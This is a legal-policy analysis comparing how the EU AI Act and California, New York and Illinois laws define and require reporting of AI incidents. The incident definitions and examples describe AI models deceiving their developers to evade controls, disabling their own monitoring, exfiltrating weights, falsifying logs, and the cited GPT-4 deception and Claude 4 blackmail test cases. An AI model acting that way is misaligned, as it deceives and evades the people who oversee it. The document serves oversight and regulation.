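# Differing legal definitions of AI incidents and the clauses that treat one report as equivalent to another

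## Which AI laws require incident reports, and from whom

An AI incident report is a notice a company sends to a public authority after something goes wrong with an AI model or product it makes. Regulators of aircraft, medicines and computer networks have collected similar reports for decades, but reporting duties written specifically for AI are new. One in the European Union began to apply in August 2025, and California's followed in January 2026. New York's and Illinois's take effect on January 1, 2027.

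The EU's AI Act uses the term "serious incident", the three American states use "critical safety incident", and the lists of events behind the two terms only partly overlap. Because the same few companies must comply with the laws of all four jurisdictions, some laws contain an equivalence clause, under which meeting another law's reporting requirements counts as meeting this one's. Such a clause is hard to use when the two laws cover different events.

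### What a report is for

In draft guidance published in 2025, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, gave four purposes for incident reporting: to detect risks early, ensure accountability, make quick action possible and build public trust. Under *Article 73* of the AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a company that has reported an incident involving a high-risk AI system must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could spoil a later inquiry into the causes. The authority then has seven days to take measures, and it must notify the Commission immediately, whether or not it has acted.

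Filing an incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The European Commission says so explicitly for reports about general-purpose models, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The California Legislature went further and exempted incident reports from the state's Public Records Act, giving up some public access in the hope that reports would be more candid.

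The reporting sequence starts only if someone decides that an event meets the legal definition. Usually the company makes that decision first, because it holds the logs. If it decides that the event doesn't qualify, the regulator will often never learn that the question came up. Suppose a model deceives its own developer to get around the company's controls, in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe, but nobody is harmed. California's list of incidents includes deliberate evasion of safeguards, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Under the EU definition, an incident or malfunction counts only if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the listed harms. California could therefore receive a report of an event that the EU never learns about.

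Borderline cases have already arisen. In September 2026, Hennis (2026) argued in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the AI Act may not have required a report submitted by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. A month later, Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considered an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, reportable but warned that future incidents may not be. The more serious worry is that companies will stay silent when in doubt, because the regulator then loses the chance to act, whereas reading an unnecessary report only takes some time. California slightly reduces the dependence on companies by also letting members of the public report, and New York will do the same.

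### The European Union

The AI Act contains two reporting duties, and which ones apply to a company depends on whether it makes an AI model, an AI system or both.

A model is the very large set of numbers that training produces, which turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. People use a model through an AI system, the product built around it, with an interface, instructions, filters and connections to other software. The Act defines a system as machine-based, capable of some autonomy, and able to infer from its inputs how to generate outputs (predictions, content, recommendations, decisions) that can influence physical or virtual environments. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that contains GPT models. One model can be part of thousands of systems, many of them from firms that did not help train it.

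**Article 73** requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report incidents to the market surveillance authority, a national regulator, of the member state where the incident occurred. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has another firm develop it, and supplies it under its own name, for payment or free. High-risk systems fall into two groups. The first is systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control. The second is AI safety components of products that are covered by the product-safety laws listed in Annex I, such as those for medical devices and toys, and that need a third-party safety assessment.

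As of December 2026, the reporting duty in Article 73 is in force on paper, having applied since August 2. In July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed much of the high-risk regime, because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the main duties of the companies that make and use them. Those sections now apply from December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from August 2, 2028 for the products in Annex I. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so its start date did not change.

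The most natural reading is that Article 73 has started to apply but does not yet cover anyone. The duty falls on providers of high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines what counts as high-risk, does not yet apply. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* supports this reading. Its entry for August 2026 lists enforcement on general-purpose models, prohibited practices, transparency and AI literacy, and it puts the high-risk rules at the two later dates. A lawyer could argue that the duty already binds providers, since the legislators amended the list of start dates in detail and left Article 73 alone. But a provider who took that view might have nowhere to send the report, because Data Protection Report (2026) found in July that most member states were not on track to have their market surveillance authorities in place by the August deadline.

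When the later dates arrive, most high-risk systems already on the market will stay outside the Act, including its reporting duty, unless their design changes significantly. The Omnibus also removed machinery from the direct scope of Article 73. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by August 2028.

The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. When one company or corporate group makes both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it, the report goes to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, instead of a national authority. Reports on AI built into the very large online platforms and search engines that the EU supervises centrally also go to the AI Office. The AI Office then passes the information to the member state where the provider or its legal representative is based. If OpenAI sold a hiring tool built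 on its own model, it would report to the AI Office, while a German start-up selling a rival tool built on the same model would report to the authority in the country where the incident happened. National authorities still receive the reports for some systems built on a company's own model, including those for critical infrastructure, the courts and the products in Annex I.

**Article 55** sets the duty for models, and its status is much clearer. It applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which are models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). These providers must track serious incidents, document them and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities.

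This duty has applied since August 2, 2025, and the Omnibus did not delay it (National Law Review). The Commission promised a year of leniency to companies that had signed its voluntary code of practice. That year ended on August 2, 2026, when enforcement for general-purpose models began. In November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

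The European Commission (2025) limited its draft guidance to Article 73 and has issued a different template for models. Both duties use the term "serious incident", but its definition refers to an incident or malfunction of an AI system, which is an odd fit for the duty on model makers.

### California, New York and Illinois

The American state laws apply only to frontier developers, which are companies that train models above a set computing threshold. California sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure, and counts later fine-tuning toward it. A company becomes a frontier developer when it begins training such a model, even if it has not released or sold anything. Frontier developers of any size must report incidents. Those whose annual revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million are classed as large frontier developers and have extra duties,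 such as publishing a safety framework.

California's law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, enacted on September 29, 2025 according to AGORA's *California SB 53*. It took effect on January 1, 2026, and of the three state laws it is the only one in force in December 2026. Reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, the agency that also coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes. The form is short. The version of the statute at Counsel Stack has four items:

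- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short and plain description
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

The second item requires the company to justify its classification in writing. The fourth concerns models that a company uses internally before, or instead of, releasing them. Large developers must also send the office confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from such internal use. The state attorney general enforces the law and can seek civil penalties, as Brookings explains.

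New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) used the term "safety incident" when the legislature passed it in 2025. On March 27, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment that brought the law closer to California's and changed the term to "critical safety incident". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the two states also use the same definition of catastrophic risk, and the New York report has the same four items. Davis Polk writes that frontier developers of every size must report, as in California.

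The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so no one has to report to New York yet. Reports will go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the office can make its own rules, so the two states' requirements could still differ in practice even though much of the text is the same. The state attorney general enforces the act, and private parties cannot sue under it, according to IRMI.

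Illinois joined them on July 6, 2026, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It became the third state with a comprehensive frontier AI law and the first to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as New York's, but large developers' safety framework and audit obligations don't begin until January 2028. A frontier developer in Illinois must report each critical safety incident to both a state agency and the Attorney General. The deadline is 72 hours, the same as in New York, compared with 15 days in California, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

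### South Korea, Brazil and China

Other countries use still other terms. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators of the most compute-intensive systems to monitor and respond to "AI-related safety incidents". The AI bill that Brazil's Senate approved in December 2024 uses a phrase that translates as "serious security incidents". China's nearest established term is "cybersecurity incident", which comes from general rules for network operators that its internet regulator brought into force in November 2025.

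### One company under several laws

None of these laws stops applying merely because another one applies. The AI Act covers any provider that places a model or system on the EU market, wherever it is headquartered. Whether the state laws apply depends on how much computing a company used in training and on whether it has a connection to the state. A company with customers across the United States will have that connection in every state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect set a national compliance standard, because developers of the most advanced models will operate them in those states and nationwide.

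California's computing threshold is 10^26 operations and the EU's is 10^25, so a company that counts as a frontier developer under California law and offers that model in Europe will presumptively fall under Article 55 as well. A developer whose largest model took 3 × 10^25 operations would owe reports to the AI Office but not to the states. The table follows three kinds of company as the start dates arrive. It assumes that each does business in the EU and in all three states, and that any high-risk system is new or has changed significantly since the rules began.

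| Company | Receives its reports in December 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | From December 2, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains a model above 10^26 operations and sells a hiring tool built on it | EU AI Office; California Office of Emergency Services | Also the New York office; the Illinois agency and Attorney General | The same bodies, with a separate Article 73 duty to the AI Office for the hiring tool |
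| Trains a model between 10^25 and 10^26 operations and sells access to the model only | EU AI Office | EU AI Office | EU AI Office |
| Builds a hiring tool on another company's model | Nobody, in practice | Nobody, in practice | Market surveillance authority of the EU country where the incident occurred |

Internal use complicates the top row, because a frontier developer can owe a state report on a model it has never released. The state forms include a question about internal use. The AI Act mostly covers models and systems on the market, and it excludes AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development (see the marked-up text from Osborne Clarke, 2026). A developer could therefore have to report an accident with an unreleased research model to three states but not to the EU.

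A developer may have to report an incident to more recipients once it has released the model. Suppose that in February 2027 a frontier developer loses control of a model it sells in Europe and across the United States, and a person dies as a result. If the event meets each law's definition, the company must report it to the AI Office in Brussels, California's emergency office, the new office within New York's financial regulator, and both the state agency and the Attorney General in Illinois.

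## How the legal definitions differ

The company in that example owes all five reports only if the death fits each law's definition. The European definition covers almost any failure of an AI system that leads to one of four harmful outcomes. California's definition, which New York has copied, covers only four kinds of event. A death that involves a model can therefore be a serious incident under European law without being a critical safety incident under California law.

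Each definition has five parts: the object involved (a model or a system), the kind of event, the harm that must follow, the link between the event and the harm, and how the definition treats events that harm nobody.

### The EU: almost any malfunction, four kinds of harm

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition in Article 3(49) of the AI Act. An "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system is serious if at least one of these outcomes follows from it, whether directly or indirectly:

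- a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption to the running of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations in EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or to the environment

The event part of the definition excludes very little. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* lists the examples in the Commission's draft guidance, which include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behavior. Any large AI product has such problems at times. If a hospital's triage system goes offline for an hour, the outage must be reported only if a patient dies or suffers serious harm as a result.

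Under the EU AI Act, a single death is enough to make an incident serious. The Act sets no minimum sum for property damage, so only the word "serious" distinguishes a dented car from a burned-down warehouse. DLA Piper notes that many of the definition's terms are undefined or vague, and that industry has complained about the confusion. The wording on infrastructure is the strictest, because the disruption must be irreversible as well as serious. Read literally, it excludes most blackouts, since power is usually restored, although a blackout that kills someone would count because of the death.

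The wording on fundamental rights covers breaches of legal obligations and does not require an injury. A hiring system that marks women down can breach EU discrimination law even if no applicant finds out. The wording also omits the word "serious", so on its face it covers small breaches as well as large ones. California's and New York's definitions contain nothing similar.

AI systems often cause harm through people who rely on them. For example, a system misreads a scan, the doctor trusts the result, and the patient goes untreated. The definition covers such cases because it includes the word "indirectly", but it doesn't specify how indirect the link between event and harm can be.

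### Applying the EU definition to models

Article 55 applies this system-based definition to model developers. According to recital 115, one of the Act's explanatory passages, the duty arises when the development or use of a model causes a serious incident. On that reading, the harm still appears in a system, and the developer has to work out whether its model was a cause.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose drafting was led by independent experts the Commission appointed, also uses the Act's four harms but applies them to a model's involvement. A company that signs the code reports when its model's involvement directly or indirectly led to one of those harms, or when it has good reason to suspect this. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the report must cover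 the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's part in it and the root cause.

This makes the same four harms reportable in more cases. Suppose a start-up builds a travel-planning app on another company's model, the app sends a hiker along a closed mountain path, and the hiker dies. Travel planning isn't a high-risk use, so the start-up won't have to report the death under Article 73, even once that duty applies in practice. The model's developer may have to report it under Article 55, but might never hear about it because any complaint would go to the start-up. The code addresses this by requiring signatories to watch outside sources such as media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users, other developers and third parties a clear way to report incidents to them, as the Future of Life Institute explains.

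The code also goes beyond the four harms. Its reporting schedule has a separate entry for serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model, such as cyberattacks and the theft of model weights. (The weights are the numbers that make up a model, and anyone with a copy can run it.) The entry also covers a model copying out its own weights. Article 3(49) doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, and a voluntary code can't amend the Act. A signatory that loses its weights to hackers should therefore report the theft even if nobody gets hurt, while a company that never signed could plausibly argue that it doesn't have to report it. The AI Office might answer, also plausibly, that stealing weights is itself serious harm to property.

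### California: four kinds of event

In SB 53, the California Legislature limited critical safety incidents to four events:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", and outside any test designed to bring out such behavior

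"Catastrophic risk" has a long definition of its own. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. All of that harm must come from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

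- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition also excludes three kinds of risk: risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and risks of harm from a model combined with other software, if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

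The 50-person threshold applies only to catastrophes. For stolen weights and loss of control, one injured person is enough, and the injury need not be serious. If an operator loses control of a frontier model that is running a warehouse robot, and the robot breaks a worker's finger, that is a critical safety incident for the developer. In the EU, a broken finger may well not count as "serious harm" to health.

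SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control". This is probably the most important gap in the statute, because when a model's weights are secure, whether a single death is reportable depends on that term. For example, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) might misunderstand an instruction and shut off a ventilation system, killing someone. The developer could say that the model made an error but was under control throughout. A regulator could reply that nobody was in a position to stop it.

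The word "foreseeable" causes a different problem. Under a literal reading, a disaster that nobody could have foreseen is not a catastrophic risk that has materialized, however many people it kills. A company would struggle to defend that reading publicly after 200 deaths, and many such disasters would count as loss of control anyway. Still, a duty to report unexpected events would work better if it also covered unforeseeable ones.

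Cyberattacks count toward catastrophic risk only when the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. An attack that causes $3 billion in damage falls outside that part of the definition if a criminal gang directs the frontier model step by step. The definition has no such condition for weapons, so expert-level help to a human attacker is enough.

The event involving deception is the only one of the four that requires no harm, but the model must deceive its own developer, so lying to a customer doesn't qualify. The exception for testing applies only to evaluations designed to bring out the behavior. If a model disables its own monitoring during an ordinary coding test, the developer can't rely on the exception, although it could still argue that the episode didn't materially increase catastrophic risk.

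SB 53 contains a second, wider definition of a critical safety incident in its whistleblower protections, which are part of the state's Labor Code. Under this definition, an incident can involve any foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data), regardless of how much computing power its training used. Theft of weights counts if it leads to property damage, even without an injury. The wider definition helps determine which employees are protected, since the protections cover staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents, but it doesn't change what the company must report. The mismatch may be left over from earlier drafts of the bill, which covered foundation models generally.

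Another provision encourages developers to report critical safety incidents involving foundation models that are not frontier models, but the definition that governs reporting excludes such incidents. The legislature apparently wanted reports of similar events involving smaller models. The wording shows how easily a statute's reporting provisions can fail to match its own definitions.

### New York's two versions

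In 2025, New York's legislators wrote a broader definition. Under the New York Legislature's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), a "safety incident" was either a known case of "critical harm" or one of four lesser events, provided the event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The four were:

- a model acting autonomously, other than at a user's request
- theft, malicious use, accidental release or escape of the model's weights, or unauthorized access to them
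- critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorized use of the model

Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or through conduct by a model that would be a crime if a human did it. The 2025 text also attributed harm inflicted by another person to the developer's activities only if those activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable consequence, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

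The 2025 act also covered some smaller models. A model made by distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a larger frontier model, could qualify if the computing cost more than $5 million.

The 2026 amendment repealed all of this. The replacement, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's four events, catastrophic risk thresholds and exclusions almost word for word. The remaining differences are outside the definition. New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at accredited universities there.

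### The definitions side by side

The California column in this table also describes New York's amended law. It leaves out the wider definition in California's Labor Code.

| Part | EU: serious incident | California: critical safety incident | New York's repealed 2025 text: safety incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | AI system | Frontier model | Frontier model, including some distilled models |
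| Kind of event | Any incident or malfunction | Tampering with or theft of weights; catastrophe of a listed type; loss of control; deception of the developer | Critical harm; autonomous behavior; theft, misuse or escape of weights; failure of controls; unauthorized use |
| Harm required | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible infrastructure disruption; breach of fundamental-rights obligations | Weights and loss of control: death or any bodily injury. Catastrophe: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Deception: none | Critical harm: 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. Other events: none |
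| Link between event and harm | "Directly or indirectly leads to" | Weights: "results in". Loss of control: "causing". Catastrophe: the developer's activity must "materially contribute" | "Caused or materially enabled", with extra conditions if another person inflicted the harm |
| Does an event without harm count? | No, though a breach of rights obligations needs no injury | Only deception that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Yes, with demonstrable evidence of increased risk |

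California's definition of an AI *model* closely resembles the EU's definition of an AI *system*, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces beside Article 73, so the two terms in the top row differ less than they appear to. California's scope is narrower because the model must also be general-purpose and its training must exceed the state's computing threshold.

### Where the definitions overlap

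California's and New York's definitions of a critical safety incident now cover the same events. California's Labor Code definition covers all of these events and more, because it applies to foundation models, which include every frontier model, and adds property damage to the cases of stolen weights. New York's 2025 definition only partly overlaps with its replacement. The 2025 definition covered more events without harm. However, if a model ran out of control and injured one person, it required a report only if the event also showed an increased risk of critical harm. The amended text has no such condition.

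The EU's definition and California's also overlap only in part, but both cover large catastrophes. If terrorists use a frontier model's expert-level help to release a pathogen and 200 people die, the event can be a "serious incident" under the EU's definition, a "critical safety incident" under California's and a "safety incident" under New York's old one. The EU's definition covers an "incident or malfunctioning". A model that follows a terrorist's instructions has not malfunctioned, but its misuse may still count as an "incident", since that word would add nothing if it covered only malfunctions.

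The EU's definition covers many more smaller harms than California's. The hiker's death could be a serious incident in the EU, but it isn't a critical safety incident in California unless someone can describe a bad route suggestion as loss of control. Damage of $200 million from a faulty industrial control system, or a chemical release that poisons a river without injuring anyone, could also be a serious incident without being a critical safety incident. The gang's $3 billion cyberattack would be serious harm to property under the EU definition if the model's involvement led to it, even indirectly. California's definition doesn't cover that attack unless another element is present, such as the model evading someone's control.

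Other events fall under the state definitions alone. For example, loss of control might cause a minor injury, like the broken finger, or a model might deceive its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe but harms nobody. The EU code's entry on cybersecurity breaches would cover a model that copies out its own weights, but probably not one that only falsifies the logs its developer uses to monitor it.

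The laws differ most on the theft of model weights. Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies a frontier model's weights and nobody gets hurt. The EU's code calls for companies that have signed it to report the theft. New York's 2025 text would have required a report if the theft gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk. The current incident definitions in California and New York don't cover the theft, although emergency planners in both states would surely want to know about it. If the thieves use the model to injure someone a year later, the theft becomes a critical safety incident, but by then a report can do little to contain it.

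A bill in the Illinois General Assembly widens California-style wording on catastrophic risk by adding a separate "child safety incident", which involves death or bodily injury to a minor. Such a definition could cover a single injury without any loss of control, much as the EU's does, but only for children.

### Why events without harm dropped out

California's definition was broader in the summer of 2025. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July 16 hearing, described a bill that treated any unauthorized access to a foundation model's weights as a critical safety incident, whether or not it hurt anyone. Deception of the developer counted even without a link to catastrophic risk, and loss of control counted if it damaged property. A model that merely assisted a human's cyberattack could contribute to a catastrophic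 risk.

By September most of that was gone. The same committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for a hearing on September 11, lists the changes that had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". One limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed it unless amended. Another change, which the list omits, broadened the bill by lowering the threshold for catastrophic risk from more than 100 people to more than 50.

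Appeasing opponents explains the narrower text but does little to justify it. A better argument is that the July wording on deception was too broad. Read literally, it would have required a report whenever a model misled its developer about a minor matter to get around a control. A large number of such reports could make the important ones easy to miss. That argument is much weaker for stolen weights, since thefts of frontier weights should be rare and every one matters.

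The harm requirement also fits poorly with the committee's stated purpose for reporting. Staff wrote that the system aims to identify and mitigate potential harms "before escalating into catastrophes". Under the final text, a developer must report three of the four kinds of event only after someone has suffered harm. The analysis cited two examples of models evading oversight. GPT-4 told a hired worker that it was a person with impaired vision, and Claude 4 threatened to blackmail an engineer in a staged scenario. Neither would clearly be reportable, because both happened in tests and GPT-4 deceived the worker, not OpenAI.

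The record contains a more substantial reason for the list of weapons, crimes and loss of control. The working group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened after vetoing an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047, had recommended focusing on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond that of existing technologies such as search engines. The committee applied this to pathogens, reasoning that a search engine might direct someone to information about the deadliest known ones, while a frontier model could guide a user in making a new one. The same reasoning supports the exclusion for information that is already public. It also explains why California's list omits ordinary accidents, such as a death caused by a chatbot's bad medical advice.

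New York's original sponsors had similar dangers in mind. On a New York State Senate page, they cited scams, surveillance and OpenAI's warning that its latest model could help experts plan the reproduction of a known biological threat. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless California's law replaced its entire text. She and Assemblymember Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, then agreed on a compromise that used much of California's text and kept several of New York's provisions. That compromise replaced the sponsors' broader definition with the one New York now shares with California. New York's legislators still wrote in the amended act's findings that timely reports should inform authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks", a purpose that the 2025 wording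 served better.

Hochul's signing statement, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes, also says that if an unaffiliated third party has altered a model, the developer's incident report may describe the limits of what the developer knows. This matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, because the original developer may have no logs of what happened.

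EU legislators narrowed their definition in a similar way. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act included incidents that "might have led or might lead" to harm, but the final definition covers only an incident that "leads to" harm.

New York could restore some of what it dropped without another legislative vote. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), New York's regulator can make rules to update the state's law, while California relies on recommendations to its legislature. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer each year, but not the definition of a critical safety incident. New York's amended act allows the new office to consider additional reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency. The office could try to use that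 power to require reports of stolen weights even when nobody has been hurt, without changing the definition.

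## Classifying and reporting one event under several laws

A company that has an incident must apply these differing definitions as they stand. Suppose a developer trains models using more than 10^26 operations and has signed the EU's code of practice. It sells a medical scan reader and a hiring tool, both built on its own model, in Europe and the United States. When something goes wrong, its staff have to record the facts, test them against each definition, work out when each reporting period began, file the reports, and keep them up to date. They will often have to do several of these at once, because New York's deadline can pass before anyone knows the cause.

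### Recording the facts

One record can serve every law if it includes even the details that matter under only one of them. For the American states, it has to show whether anyone suffered a bodily injury, however slight, and whether the company was using the model internally. If the behavior appeared during a test, the record also has to show what the test was designed to bring out. For the EU, it has to list the countries where the affected people live, because their location can shorten a 15-day deadline to two days. All the deadlines depend on somebody's knowledge, so the record should log who learned what and when.

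Much of this information will come from customers. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives a hospital or employer that uses a high-risk system 24 hours to tell the provider about a serious incident. If the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, the customer takes over the provider's reporting duties. If a developer doesn't check its incident inbox over a weekend, a customer could file a report before Monday, with much less information about the cause.

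The provider of a high-risk system must tell the EU authorities before making any change that could compromise the inquiry into the cause of a fault, even to fix the fault. The European Commission's draft mentions software updates, configuration changes, overwritten training data and modified log files. A short notice before the patch is released meets the requirement, and keeping a copy of the old version makes the patch easier to defend later.

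### Testing the facts

Staff need to test the event against each definition separately and record the result, even when the event doesn't qualify. For California and New York, they check whether it fits any of four categories. For the EU, they check whether one of the listed harms occurred and then whether there is a causal link, which is usually harder to establish.

The European Commission's draft treats a malfunction as a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would probably not have occurred without it. Under that wording, a fatally ill patient who dies in June instead of December because software missed a tumor has arguably suffered a different harm. The draft excludes unforeseeable misuse, so a death doesn't count if nobody could have foreseen that a clinic would run the software on images it was never meant to read.

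The draft guidance also changes the answer in some borderline cases. Its list of serious harms to health includes temporary impairment of a body function, so the warehouse worker's broken finger could count in the EU after all. It limits fundamental-rights breaches to those that significantly interfere with people's rights on a large scale. A developer shouldn't rely too heavily on either point, since Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft after the Omnibus became law. Before the Act took effect, *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) identified assessing the threshold for serious incidents uniformly as a key problem.

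### When each deadline starts

The deadlines differ in length, but the starting points cause more trouble.

| Duty | The period starts when | First report due | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | The provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the serious incident | Immediately once a causal link is established or reasonably likely. At the latest: 2 days for infrastructure disruption or a widespread infringement, 10 days for a death, 15 days for the rest | A complete report, if the first was incomplete |
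| EU, code of practice (models) | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | 2 days for infrastructure disruption, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for the other harms | At least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then a final report within 60 days |
| California | The developer discovers the critical safety incident | 15 days | Optional |
| New York | The developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours | Optional |
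| California and New York, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | The developer discovers that risk | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | None specified |

The reporting section of California's statute, in the version at Counsel Stack, doesn't explain what "discovering" an incident means, so a developer could argue that it hasn't discovered a *critical safety incident* until its lawyers conclude that the event is one. New York's act leaves much less room for this argument. Governor Hochul's signing memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine quotes, mentioned only the developer's own determination as the start of the reporting period. Under the text that the New York State Senate publishes, the period can also start when the developer learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, even if its legal review isn't finished.

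The 24-hour rule applies only when a critical safety incident has already occurred and poses an imminent risk. Suppose a developer learns that the people who stole its model plan to attack a hospital tomorrow. Nobody has been hurt yet, so on a literal reading neither state's AI law requires a warning, though any sensible company would call the police. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* similarly notes that in California a company doesn't have to tell the Office of Emergency Services about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

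When the 24-hour rule applies, the warning can go to a different body from the ordinary report. The ordinary deadline in both states is "subject to" the 24-hour rule. This leaves some doubt about whether a company that has warned the police must still file the ordinary report, so the safe course is to do both.

Article 73, in the text on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires immediate reporting and sets an outer limit. A provider that establishes a probable causal link on day three can't wait until day 15. The phrase "or, where applicable, the deployer" is ambiguous. It most naturally means that the deployer's knowledge counts when the deployer is the one reporting. It could also mean that the provider's time starts running when a hospital using the system learns of a death, even if the hospital tells nobody for a week. A cautious provider will ask the deployer when it learned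 of the incident and count from that date if it is earlier.

Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025), the reporting deadline starts to run only when the developer learns that its model was involved, which may be long after the harm. The developer must report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that there is a causal link. Developers that haven't signed the code have no fixed deadline, because the AI Act itself requires only a report "without undue delay". The AI Office will probably judge them by the code's deadlines anyway, since *Article 55* lets developers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists.

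### What goes into a report and who can read it

A state report, with its four short items, can fit on one page. The first report under the EU's code has seven items:

- the start and end dates
- the harm and the people affected
- the chain of events
- the model
- the evidence of the model's involvement
- what the developer has done or intends to do
- what it recommends that the authorities do

The developer can leave the root cause analysis and any related patterns it has found, such as near misses, for a later report, but it has to state which information it doesn't yet have. The Commission's form for models, published on November 4, 2025, follows the same part of the code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* describes a separate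 draft form for high-risk systems, which has five sections.

Neither state requires a follow-up report. A developer could tell New York at hour 71 that it doesn't know the cause, find the cause a month later, and owe no second report. New York's new office may consider requiring information after an incident. Requiring a follow-up report would be a good use of that power, since a first report written within three days will often be wrong about the cause.

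Both states exempt incident reports from public-records requests, but other officials can read them. California's attorney general or Office of Emergency Services may send a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. CalMatters (2025) says these copies may be redacted where companies claim trade secrets. New York's office may send reports to other government bodies, where they remain exempt from disclosure. It must consider sending them to the attorney general, who can sue the developer.

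In the EU, a national authority must tell the Commission about each report on a high-risk system. If the report concerns fundamental rights, the authority must also tell the public bodies that protect those rights. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, but a developer should assume that a discrimination report will reach an equality regulator.

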